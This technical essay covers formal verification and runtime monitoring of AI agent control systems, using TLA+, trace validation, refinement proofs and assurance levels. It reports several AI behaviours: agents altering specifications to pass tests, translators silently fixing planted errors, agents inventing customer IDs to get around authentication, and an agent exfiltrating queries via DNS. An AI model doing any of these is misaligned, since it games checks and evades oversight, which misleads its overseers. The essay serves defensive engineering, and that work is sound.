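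Coding agents may also change a specification just to make a test pass. One agent made a model of the Kudu database match a recording by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. With this change, a delayed message could delete an entry that was supposed to be permanent. Specula caught the error because it also checks each repaired model against its invariants.

### Mistakes that disappear in translation

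A language model can also hide a mistake by correcting it, even if nobody has asked it to. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, studied this in software that translates mathematical reasoning into Lean. One correct step was that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 45$. The researchers changed 45 to 51, and Kimina, a language model trained for such translations, produced in effect:

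```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes $x$ a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. The false conclusion therefore follows from an impossible assumption, as with the contradictory price range. For the correct version of the step, Kimina had made $x$ a real number.

The full test used 12,784 correct steps and a spoiled copy of each. If a prover could prove the translation of a spoiled step, the translator had probably removed the error. All four specialized translators did this often, and the one that translated correct steps best generally did it most. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training had taught these translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The test can't detect every unfaithful translation, since a program that turned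 every correct step into $0 = 0$ and every incorrect one into $0 = 1$ would get a perfect score.

Feedback from a checker can make these corrections more likely. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was a student's small slip that made a formula meaningless, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the statement until the system fixed the slip, which it did despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

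Zhang and colleagues measured how feedback from Lean affected translations of 227 university-level statements. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, Lean accepted 54 of its translations as well-formed, and two language models acting as judges considered 45 of those faithful. With Lean's error messages, these numbers rose to 203 and 127. The number of translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

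With a full set of tools, Zhang and colleagues' agent produced well-formed statements in 87.2% of cases and statements that the judge accepted in 57.7%. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, which Zhang and colleagues have since revised.) Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections, so most of the gap reflects real errors. Newer language models do far better, with the judge accepting 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When two language models reviewed the 54 rejected translations more closely, they classified only 4 as errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rate of these newer models is unknown.

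This also changes how to read a rejection. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If a share $e$ of the translations is unfaithful, the share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{0.9\,e}{0.9\,e + 0.1\,(1-e)}$$

The share of rejections that are real errors falls from 79% when 30% of translations are wrong to 8% when 1% are wrong. As language models improve, engineers who rely on such a judge will spend more of their time on false alarms.

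Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications of programs, which are closer to an agent control system than mathematical statements are. They gave six language models 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and asked them to specify each one with a contract in Verus. They ran each contract on known inputs and outputs, including inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote contracts that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open-weight models for between 21% and 26%. The failed contracts left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

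These language models are several generations old, so the percentages probably understate what current ones can do. Two other findings may last longer. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a faulty contract, it solved 153 in ordinary code, so it could often do a task it had failed to specify. When asked to judge its own faulty contracts, it approved 49 of 191. The language model that wrote an invariant should therefore not be its only reviewer.

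The verifier's acceptance is even weaker evidence that a contract says what was meant. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 42.3% of the generated programs and contracts that Verus accepted passed three further checks without a warning: one for vacuous contracts, one for behavior on known examples, and one for equivalence with a reference contract. Some warnings are false alarms, because failing to prove two contracts equivalent doesn't show that they differ. Others result from faults in the reference contract. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts and found likely defects in 36. After they restored a missing guarantee in one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

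### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, posted about asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus report that some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, and others that nobody knew what the proofs established. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. They accept that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find more, but argue that it can't show that the code is correct. If Claude reads TypeScript and writes Lean, the Lean is Claude's interpretation of the program. It may leave out the handling of an error, or assume that one operation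 always finishes before the next begins, and a proof about the Lean version would not reveal either mistake. An agent whose goal is to complete a proof also has a reason to weaken the theorem when it should report a bug.

The company benefits if customers believe they still need experts, but its argument holds even for readers who don't trust the company. Engineers can confirm a reported bug by making the real program fail, whether or not the specification was accurate. They have no such test for a report of "no errors", which is only as reliable as the model and properties used to produce it. *Specula* relies on being able to confirm bugs this way. Cheng, Su and colleagues used specifications written by agents to find 249 bugs in 48 systems, and their software tries to reproduce each violation in the running code before reporting it. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the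 team reported. The researchers offer no formal guarantee that a specification includes everything important, and the software can miss a bug that depends on something the specification leaves out.

The refund gate's engineers could therefore let a language model draft the TLA+ and investigate every violation that TLC finds. Before relying on a pass, they should test the draft as they would their own work, using negative models that the language model has not seen. Otherwise the language model could adjust the specification until those particular negative models fail, much as the agent working on Kudu adjusted its model to fit a recording.

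## Tying the checked model to the running system

Suppose the refund gate's engineers have proved `NeverLate` for Design 2 and tested the specification thoroughly. A programmer then writes code for stop orders that counts the requests in the phase "checked", finds none, and sets the stop flag a few milliseconds later. If the gate checks a request in between, it can still pay that refund after the stop order. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to this code because the code implements a different design.

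The same thing happens with well-studied protocols. Raft has a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and a detailed implementation guide, yet Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every implementation that the testing company Antithesis had examined. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) explains that many programmers had departed from the protocol's assumptions, redesigned parts of it for speed, or added extensions that no proof covered. Ouyang and colleagues found that specifications rarely include the optimizations in the code.

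Engineers can narrow this gap in four main ways. They can generate the code from the model or prove that the code follows it. Either approach covers every run. They can also compare logs of the running code with the model, or give the code and an executable version of the model the same inputs and compare the results. These two comparisons cover only the runs that take place. Finally, they can add a runtime monitor, a program that blocks or reports steps that break a rule. A monitor doesn't show that the code matches the model, but it can prevent some of the consequences when they differ.

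### Proving that the code follows the model

Code *refines* a model if every run of the code, viewed at the model's level of detail, is a run of the model. To prove this, engineers define a function $f$ that maps each state of the code to a state of the model. For the refund gate, $f$ would take each request's phase from its database row and `halted` from the stop flag, and ignore details such as open network connections. The real gate doesn't store `late`, so the engineers would add that variable to their description of the code for the proof.

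They then prove two things about the code's reachable states:

$$\textit{Init}_{\text{code}}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \textit{Init}_{\text{model}}(f(s))$$

$$s \to_{\text{code}} t \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) \to_{\text{model}} f(t) \ \text{ or } \ f(s) = f(t)$$

The first formula means that the code starts in a state the model allows. The second means that each step of the code either is a step of the model or leaves all three of the model's variables unchanged. `Spec` allows steps of the second kind because the code does things the model leaves out, such as opening a database connection. By induction, every run of the code is then a run of Design 2, so the code satisfies `NeverLate` too.

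The programmer's faulty code breaks the second condition. When it sets the flag while a request is checked, the corresponding step in the model would be a `Halt` that Design 2 forbids.

*IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues) applied refinement to complete distributed systems. It used refinement to reason about the protocol, where several computers act at once, and Hoare logic to reason about the code on each computer. Hoare logic describes what sequential code does by stating conditions that are true before and after it runs.

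Generating the code avoids a separate proof for each program, but someone has to trust the generator. Tolmach and Klaus describe how to prove a translator correct by showing that it handles each construct of the language correctly, then extending the result to whole programs by induction on their structure. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved it correct this way. When engineers find a mistake in one of a translator's rules, they can correct it for every program at once. A language model that translates programs offers no comparable guarantee of correctness, and engineers have to correct its mistakes one output at a time.

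Few teams attempt refinement proofs for distributed programs. Merz (2025), in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, calls them "tedious, if possible at all", because the program is much more detailed than the specification. Language models have made proofs far less work, but Antithesis points out that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's large proofs about compiled code cover only single-threaded programs.

Verus may eventually help, since it can hold the specification, the proof and the Rust code in one language (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026, *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*). So far, moving a TLA+ model into Verus adds another step that needs proof. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) reviews a system in which language models translate TLA+ into Verus and prove its properties there. The system's developers have not proved that the Verus version means the same as the original, and they leave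 the proof about Rust code to future work.

### Bugs in verified systems

Even a proof about the code does not cover all the software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi's implementation of Raft, and a data store called Chapar.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
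|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Chapar server applied a duplicated message twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make IronFleet's tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once |
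| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs in the shim layer could crash or hang a server, and some could lose data. Verdi, for instance, deleted its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both. Verdi also crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function in the code generated from the verified source ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory use.

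Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable its protection against duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew of the omission and did not consider this protection part of the guarantee they had set out to prove.

The zero in the last row is good evidence for verification, because the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but all the bugs found in them lay where verified and unverified parts meet, usually in components of a few hundred lines. The researchers built tests for those components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

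In the refund gate, the equivalent component is the code that sends instructions to the payment provider. If that code resends an instruction because the provider's reply was slow, the provider may pay twice even though the gate took only one `Pay` step. `NeverLate` would still hold. The engineers can test for double payments with a simulated provider that delays, loses and repeats its replies.

### Checking logs against the model

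Trace validation takes much less work than a refinement proof. The engineers make the gate record each step in a log, then use TLC to check whether the log is a run of Design 2. For a single request, the results would include these:

| Log | Run of Design 2? |
|---|---|
| Propose, Approve, Check, Pay | Yes |
| Propose, Approve, Halt | Yes |
| Propose, Check | No, because the gate can only check an approved request |
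| Propose, Approve, Check, Halt, Pay | No, because `Halt` has to wait while a request is checked |

If the gate produces the log "Propose, Check", the code, the model or the logging is wrong. The code may have a bug that skips approval. The shop may have decided that refunds under $5 need no approval, and nobody updated the model. Or the clerk may have approved the request without the gate recording it. The engineers need to know the cause before changing anything, because if they relax the model until it accepts the log, they may turn a bug into permitted behavior.

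To run the comparison, the engineers write a second TLA+ module that reads the log line by line. At each line it allows only the step named there, and only if the recorded values match. TLC then looks for at least one run of the model that fits the whole log. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, express this as

$$T \cap S \neq \emptyset$$

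where $T$ is the set of runs that fit the log and $S$ is the set of runs that the model allows.

An incomplete log can hide a fault because it fits many runs. If the gate doesn't log stop orders, the late payment in the last row of the table would appear as "Propose, Approve, Check, Pay", which Design 2 accepts. The timing of log entries also matters because `Halt` in Design 2 is the moment a stop order takes effect. If the gate logs the supervisor's click instead, correct runs will fail the check.

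Even complete logs show agreement only for the runs that produced them. Suppose the shop has deployed Design 1 by mistake and compares its logs with Design 2. Every log passes until a stop order arrives while a request is in the phase "checked". If some request is in that phase 1% of the time and supervisors give one stop order a month, the engineers would see millions of ordinary refunds pass and wait about eight years on average before a log exposed the mistake.

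The engineers can find it much sooner by forcing the events to happen in the unlucky order. In a test, they hold back the payment after the check, give a stop order, and then let the payment continue. TLC's counterexample to Design 1 lists these events in order, and *AgentRFC* replays counterexamples against real software in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues' software inserts pauses into a program to force a chosen order of events, and it reproduced 98% of the violations it had classified as real bugs.

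An accepted log also doesn't show that the model is strict enough, because a model that allows every step at any time accepts every log. Such a model would fail the check of `NeverLate`. Engineers therefore need trace validation to confirm that the model allows what the code did, and model checking to confirm that every behavior the model allows is safe.

### What trace validation has found

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) keeps tamper-evident records on a group of servers, using a protocol that evolved from Raft. Howard and colleagues wrote a TLA+ model of the protocol years after the C++ code went into use, and compared the two with trace validation. Adding 15 log statements and adapting the tests took about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the model took about two engineer-months, which included adding features to TLC and deciding whether each mismatch came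 from an error in the code or in the model.

Some mismatches were only differences in step size. For example, CCF's servers handle a new leader's term number and its log entries in one step, but the model used two. The team combined the two steps in the module that reads the logs and left the model as it was. Since one matching run is enough, they also changed TLC's search to follow a single possibility to the end of the log before trying another. This cut one check from about an hour to less than a second.

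The whole effort found six serious bugs in the protocol's design or code, five of them violations of safety, and the team fixed them all before they affected customers. The methods worked best in combination:

- TLC searched the model for 48 hours on a 128-core machine and found that servers counted votes wrongly while the group's membership was changing.
- A log mismatch showed that a leader could lower its record of how much data another server had stored. The model did not allow this. After the team changed one line of the model to match the code, TLC found a 34-state run in which the leader treated data as permanent too early. The team turned the run into an ordinary test, and the code failed it.
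- One existing test had been triggering a bug that could erase permanent data. The test passed anyway, because its own conditions were too weak, but its log did not match the model.

CCF repeats these checks automatically as the code changes, which helps keep the model up to date. The checks cover only test logs, because the production version of CCF leaves out the logging. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a system at Datadog, a monitoring software company, that compares production behavior with TLA+ specifications. The system found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. Production logs can include orders of events that no tester thought of. However, checking a refund gate's logs afterwards would reveal a late payment only once the money had gone.

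In November 2026, Antithesis combined trace validation with proof. Its staff had Claude Fable 5.2 infer TLA+ models from the code of two widely used Raft libraries, etcd's and HashiCorp's. The staff chose which features to model and reviewed the safety properties themselves. They then alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The staff continued until they could prove the models correct and every test run conformed to them.

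The finished proofs cover the libraries' own designs, including extensions such as snapshots, with the necessary fixes and workarounds applied. They establish Election Safety, which means that no term has two leaders, among other properties. The proofs apply to every run of the models, but only test runs connect the models to the code, so a library could still do something that no test triggered. Antithesis sells testing tools and benefits if customers conclude that proofs need testing, but it has published the models and proofs, so outsiders can check that part of the work. etcd's developers had already written a TLA+ model for trace validation, but it was out of date by then because nobody had kept it matched to the code.

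### Comparing results on the same inputs

If the model can run as a program, engineers can use differential testing. They generate many inputs, give each to both the model and the real software, and investigate any difference in the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a low-effort way to catch translation errors, though it doesn't prove that the two programs are equivalent. Amazon, for example, compares its Lean and Rust versions of the Cedar analyses every day.

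This method suits the refund ceiling because a permission rule takes one tool call and returns "allow" or "deny". A generator that picks amounts between $1 and $1,000 would never produce the amounts above $92 quadrillion that make Cedar's multiplication overflow, so the engineers should add extreme values.

Stop orders are harder to test this way. Whether the gate pays a refund can depend on which of two events happens first, so the model and the code may give different results from the same inputs and both be correct. Trace validation avoids the problem because it accepts any run that the model allows.

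### Blocking bad steps as they happen

A runtime monitor checks steps as the system runs, so it can block a bad step that no test covered. For the refund gate, a monitor could keep its own record of each request's phase and block payment of any request the clerk has not approved.

A monitor that reads the stop flag and then passes the payment on has the same race as Design 1, so the engineers should check a model of the monitor too. A monitor also can't enforce a liveness property such as "every request gets a decision", because it can refuse a payment but can't make the clerk answer.

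*TraceFix* combines model checking with a monitor for teams of agents that share resources. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists the agents, the locks they share and the messages they may exchange. It then writes each agent's part of the protocol in PlusCal, which a program translates into TLA+. TLC searches the result for deadlocks and other faults. If it finds one, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol, and TLC checks it again.

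*TraceFix* tested this on 48 coordination tasks, such as software development and drug discovery. TLC passed 30 of the protocols (62.5%) on the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. The first attempt succeeded for 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. In one protocol, the reviewer originally stopped after giving three approvals, even though a developer whose code later failed its tests would need another review. The repair makes the reviewer wait until every developer has finished.

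Once a protocol passes, each agent receives its part as instructions in its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the protocol's list. The researchers compared this with three other arrangements in 3,456 simulated runs, which covered all 48 tasks, two small language models, three levels of deliberately introduced faults and three repetitions. With GPT-5 mini, the stronger of the two, the results were:

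| Arrangement | Met every objective | Ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompts, without the monitor's list | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all messages and locks for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room and no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, the agents keep working but make no progress. The mediator prevented most deadlocks and livelocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, so many tasks remained unfinished.

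A separate experiment measured TLC's contribution. In 270 runs across 15 of the tasks, the researchers compared protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had not, using the monitor for both. With the protocols that had passed, deadlock and livelock fell from 31.1% to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

About one run in seven with a checked protocol therefore still got stuck, although TLC had found no deadlock in the model. The main reason is that the monitor restricts which messages and lock requests agents can make, but not their order. Suppose two agents both need locks A and B, and the protocol tells each to take A first. If one agent ignores its prompt and takes B first, each may end up holding one lock and waiting for the other. The monitor rejects nothing, because each request is allowed. TLC also did not check liveness, so its result does not rule out livelock.

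The researchers suggest that the monitor track each agent's place in the protocol and reject requests that come too early or too late. The refund gate's monitor needs the same information, because if it checked only that "pay" is a permitted operation, it would accept a payment for a pending request.

On some of the hardest tasks, TLC ran out of time and the language model simplified the protocol so that the search could finish. This sometimes removed behavior that the task needed, so TLC's result was correct for the simplified protocol but less useful for the task. Newer language models may follow their instructions more reliably than the two in these runs, but a monitor that doesn't check order will still accept the same mistakes.

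### When the agent looks for another route

None of these methods ensures that the agent will do its job. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. It reduced unsafe behavior by 65% in one study of household agents. But the guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences, not whole tasks.

This limit matters in the customer-service study mentioned earlier. Software blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe operations, but the agents completed few tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication checks. The software blocked many of these attempts too, and the agents kept inventing new identifiers without finishing the task.

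Dantas and colleagues give this result, and six of the other eight main claims in the field, the lowest of four certainty ratings. The study used one benchmark and two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, so its figures are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The survey describes two benchmarks in other domains that show a similar gap under different measures.

Enforcement doesn't always make agents less useful. Agent-C, another system in the survey, uses a solver while the language model writes a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected. With GPT-5, rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

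The shop's engineers can apply this to the refund gate without a solver. When the agent submits an order number, the gate should look it up in the shop's records, because an invented number can have the right format. If the gate refuses a request, its response should include what the agent may do next, such as ask the customer for the number. The engineers should also measure how many refund requests the agent handles both correctly and within the rules, because many blocked calls may only mean that the agent is stuck.

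### Guarantees about the physical world

Some researchers want guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This resembles the work on the refund gate, with the outside world added to the state machine.

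Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols. Dickson argued that the most worrying threats from AI involve physical processes too complex to model precisely. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a proof to apply.

A world model doesn't always have to be precise, just as Design 2 doesn't need a precise description of the language model. Engineers could include every physical outcome they can't rule out. But a looser model supports fewer conclusions. If it allows a returned parcel to contain anything, engineers can't prove that the customer sent back the right item. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to open the parcel to find out what is in it.

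Dickson's objection therefore matters more for some rules than for others. It matters little for `NeverLate`, which concerns entries in the gate's own database, but a great deal for a rule that the shop refunds only broken goods.

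## Deciding how much assurance is enough before deployment

The refund gate's engineers can support `NeverLate` with anything from a page of argument to a proof about the code, and stronger evidence usually takes more work. How much evidence a rule needs depends on what happens if it fails, so the engineers should decide for each rule separately. The shop might want a proof that the gate never pays after a stop order, but only a short written argument that it sends each customer one confirmation e-mail.

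### Five questions and five levels

The engineers can ask these questions, in this order:

1. How bad is the worst violation, and can anyone undo it? The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but nobody can make a stranger forget a confidential document. Amazon's engineers drew a similar line. Their services already had ways of detecting bugs and recovering from them, but according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, these cannot help when a bug permanently damages customers' data, so the engineers had to prevent such bugs.
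2. Can steps overlap or fail halfway? Design 1 failed because of an overlap, and any version of the gate may crash after instructing the provider and before recording that it did so. The possible orders of events soon become too many for a person to review.
3. Would anyone gain by causing a violation? An ordinary customer triggers a rare order of events only by accident, but an attacker can keep sending requests until it happens. A language model that follows instructions hidden in an e-mail counts as an adversary here.
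4. How many instances will run? Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second by about 2013. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a billion requests occurs about every 15 minutes. If many agents interact, there may also be too many of them for a model checker to search.
5. How often will the design change? A proof about last month's design may not apply to this month's.

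The answers point to one of five levels of evidence. The matching in this table is a rule of thumb, not a research result.

| Level | Evidence | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof sketch that a colleague has reviewed | People can easily undo the worst violation, and steps can't overlap or fail halfway |
| 2 | A bounded model check | Steps can overlap or fail halfway, but the worst violation is still easy to undo |
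| 3 | A model check, and conformance tests of the running code | A violation would be costly or permanent, or someone would gain by causing it |
| 4 | The same, and a machine-checked proof of the design | The stakes are as high as at level 3, and either a search can't cover all the interacting requests or agents, or one flaw would affect many installations at once |
| 5 | The same, and a proof of the code | Even a rare coding error would be disastrous, and the code is small and seldom changes |

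The levels are cumulative because a proof about a design is weak evidence about the system if nobody has compared the code with the design. For a rule that applies to each tool call separately, such as the refund ceiling, a solver replaces the model checker.

A design that changes every week needs at least as much evidence as a stable one, but its team will probably keep that evidence up to date only if automatic checks produce most of it. One solution is to move the dangerous part into a small component that rarely changes and prove only that component correct.

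### Three agents

Suppose a company's agent searches the staff handbook and answers questions about it. Every employee may read the handbook, so the worst outcome is a wrong answer, which a proof about the control system wouldn't prevent. Since the searches also don't affect one another, a reviewed proof sketch showing that the agent can only read the handbook is enough.

Someone should still test whether "only" is true. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that sent questions to an outside chatbot on September 20, 2026, during a training task that involved search. The agent sent them through DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. A tester should try to get data out of the handbook agent's environment by similar routes.

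If the agent also searches personnel files, the company needs level 3, because a leak can't be undone. It could use a solver to check the rules on who may read which file, and a model checker to examine what happens when someone loses access during a search. It would then test both in the running system.

The refund gate also belongs at level 3, because dishonest customers have a reason to attack it and its steps can overlap. The possible losses are small, since a late refund costs at most $100 and the daily cap limits the total to $1,000. The engineers don't need a proof, because the cutoff theorem covers any number of requests, but they might as well keep the one they have, since it is less than a page long.

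An agent that can delete production infrastructure needs much more assurance. Suppose it lists ten idle databases and an engineer approves the list, but another team starts using one of them before the agent deletes it. The approval is out of date by then, just as the check is in Design 1. The software could also crash after deleting a database but before recording the deletion. If somebody then creates a new database with the same name, the software deletes that one when it restarts. An attacker could also plant instructions in an error log that the agent reads. If the company runs hundreds of these agents, it should prove the design correct, and also prove the code of the small program that has permission to delete.

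Before paying for these proofs, the company should try to make the worst violation less serious. The agent could mark databases for deletion, and a separate program could delete them after seven days, with backups kept in an account the agent can't reach. People could then reverse most mistakes, so level 3 would be enough for the agent's part. The program that enforces the waiting period would still need the strongest evidence, but it would be smaller and would change less often.

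The company must also decide where a stop order acts on this agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* halts output in the infrastructure that runs the language model, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a given program. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because this infrastructure temporarily stores the result of its permission check. An agent that deletes one server a second could delete 35 in that time, and deletions already waiting in a queue might run even later. The program that carries out the deletions should therefore read the stop flag itself, in the same step as it commits to each deletion.

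### What a check or a proof is worth

All the figures in the following example are invented. A company is building a payment system. There is a 10% chance that the design contains a serious flaw, which would cost the company $500,000. A model check costs $10,000 and lowers the chance to 2%. The expected saving is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss:

$$(0.10 - 0.02) \times \$500{,}000 = \$40{,}000$$

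A machine-checked proof would cost another $60,000 and lower the chance from 2% to 1%.

| | Model check | Proof after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected saving if a flaw costs $500,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected saving if a flaw costs $20 million | $1,600,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss at which it pays for itself | $125,000 | $6 million |

The check is worthwhile at either loss, but the proof only at the larger one. The relevant loss is the total across all installations. If a thousand shops use the same software and a flaw would cost each of them $6,000, the proof pays for itself. The company should also count its customers' losses. If a loss of $20 million would bankrupt it, it may reasonably pay more for assurance than it expects to save.

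Nobody knows these probabilities for a real design. Companies publish some of the flaws that their checks find, but they rarely report how many designs they checked without finding any, and undiscovered flaws don't appear in any record. Measuring the effect of proofs would take an implausibly large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 designs with a proof and as many comparable designs without one. Intuition is a poor substitute for this data. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* attributes some of the bugs that survive testing to people's poor intuition about how often supposedly rare combinations of events occur in very busy systems.

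The benefit of the proof is especially uncertain. If most of the flaws that remain after the check are mistakes in the specification, the proof will contain them too, and it might lower the chance of a loss only from 2% to 1.9%. Even for a loss of $20 million, that would reduce the expected loss by $20,000, a third of the proof's cost.

It can be easier to calculate how far the proof would have to lower the probability to pay for itself. At a loss of $500,000, it would have to lower it by 12 percentage points, but only 2 points of risk remain after the check, so no proof at that price is worth buying. At a loss of $20 million, a reduction of 0.3 points is enough, and the engineers can discuss whether that is realistic.

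AI lowers the cost of a proof. Suppose that $8,000 of the $60,000 pays people to choose and read the theorem, and that language models cut the other $52,000 to $2,000. The proof then costs $10,000 and pays for itself when the potential loss is $1 million instead of $6 million. Repairing a proof after a design change also becomes cheaper, so frequent changes are a weaker reason to avoid proofs. But AI lowers the cost of formal models and conformance tests too, and a team that has not yet compared its code with its model should probably do that before attempting a proof.

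### How Amazon divides the work

Amazon has used formal methods on its cloud services since 2011, and its current practice resembles the five levels. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that engineers rely mostly on model checking and several kinds of testing, and reserve proof for a few critical components.

Many teams at Amazon now check designs with P instead of TLA+. The company's first TLA+ users learned it in two or three weeks, but when Amazon tried to spread it more widely, many engineers struggled because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a customer who reads a file always sees the latest version, and P exposed several design bugs early in that work.

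Engineers test the code by running whole services in a simulator that controls the timing and order of messages, so they can repeat an order of events that exposes a bug. They also cause faults on purpose. Amazon ran 733 such experiments on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale. A tool called PObserve checks logs from tests and production against the P model, much as trace validation checks logs against a TLA+ specification.

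Brooker and Desai consider proofs worth the effort for "critical security boundaries such as authorization and virtualization". Their examples include Cedar, a language for permission rules, and Firecracker, which runs customers' programs in isolated virtual machines on shared computers. The Firecracker team proved important properties of the code through which a customer's system uses simulated hardware such as a network card. Because the customer may be hostile, the team wanted a result that holds whatever the customer's system does. Similarly, an agent control system's safety rules should hold whatever the language model does.

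Amazon also gets benefits that the cost example leaves out. Engineers modeled how the Aurora database commits transactions and found a way to cut the exchange from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any safety property. In another case, a proof gave engineers confidence in faster encryption code that raised throughput by up to 94%. Brooker and Desai add that one specification can be used for model checking, testing and monitoring, which spreads the effort of writing it.

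Their article doesn't compare failure rates or costs between teams that use different methods. It is good evidence that a large company finds this mix practical, but not that the mix is best. They wrote it before the AI-written proofs of 2026 and expected language models to help mainly by making formal methods easier to adopt.

### What older safety standards require

In industries where software failures can kill people, standards already require stronger evidence when a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards.

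| Standard | Levels | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest | No recommendation for formal proof at SIL 1; "recommended" at SIL 2 and 3; "highly recommended" at SIL 4 |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | E (a failure has no effect on safety) to A (a failure could be catastrophic) | Not compulsory at any level, but developers may use formal analysis as evidence, including in place of some tests |
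| Common Criteria | Evaluation assurance levels (EAL) 1 to 7, where 7 is the strictest | Structured but not fully formal design descriptions from EAL5; a formal model of the security policy from EAL6; a formal specification and high-level design at EAL7 |

Under IEC 61508, a developer must justify omitting a highly recommended method. At safety integrity level (SIL) 4, a safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. No realistic test could run that long, so developers also need other evidence.

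The Common Criteria come closest to the work on the refund gate. From EAL6 up, the developer must prove that a model of the product can't reach an insecure state, which is the type of claim an inductive invariant proves. Even EAL7, the highest level, doesn't require a formal proof of the code.

For level A software, DO-178C requires tests showing that every condition in each decision in the code can change the result on its own. The refund gate checks that a request is approved and that there is no stop order, so three tests are enough to meet this requirement: one where both conditions are true, one where only the approval is missing, and one where only the stop order blocks the refund. Design 1 would pass all three, because none of them includes a stop order that arrives between the check and the payment. Adopting this aviation requirement would therefore not protect the shop from this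 race.

### Guidance for agents

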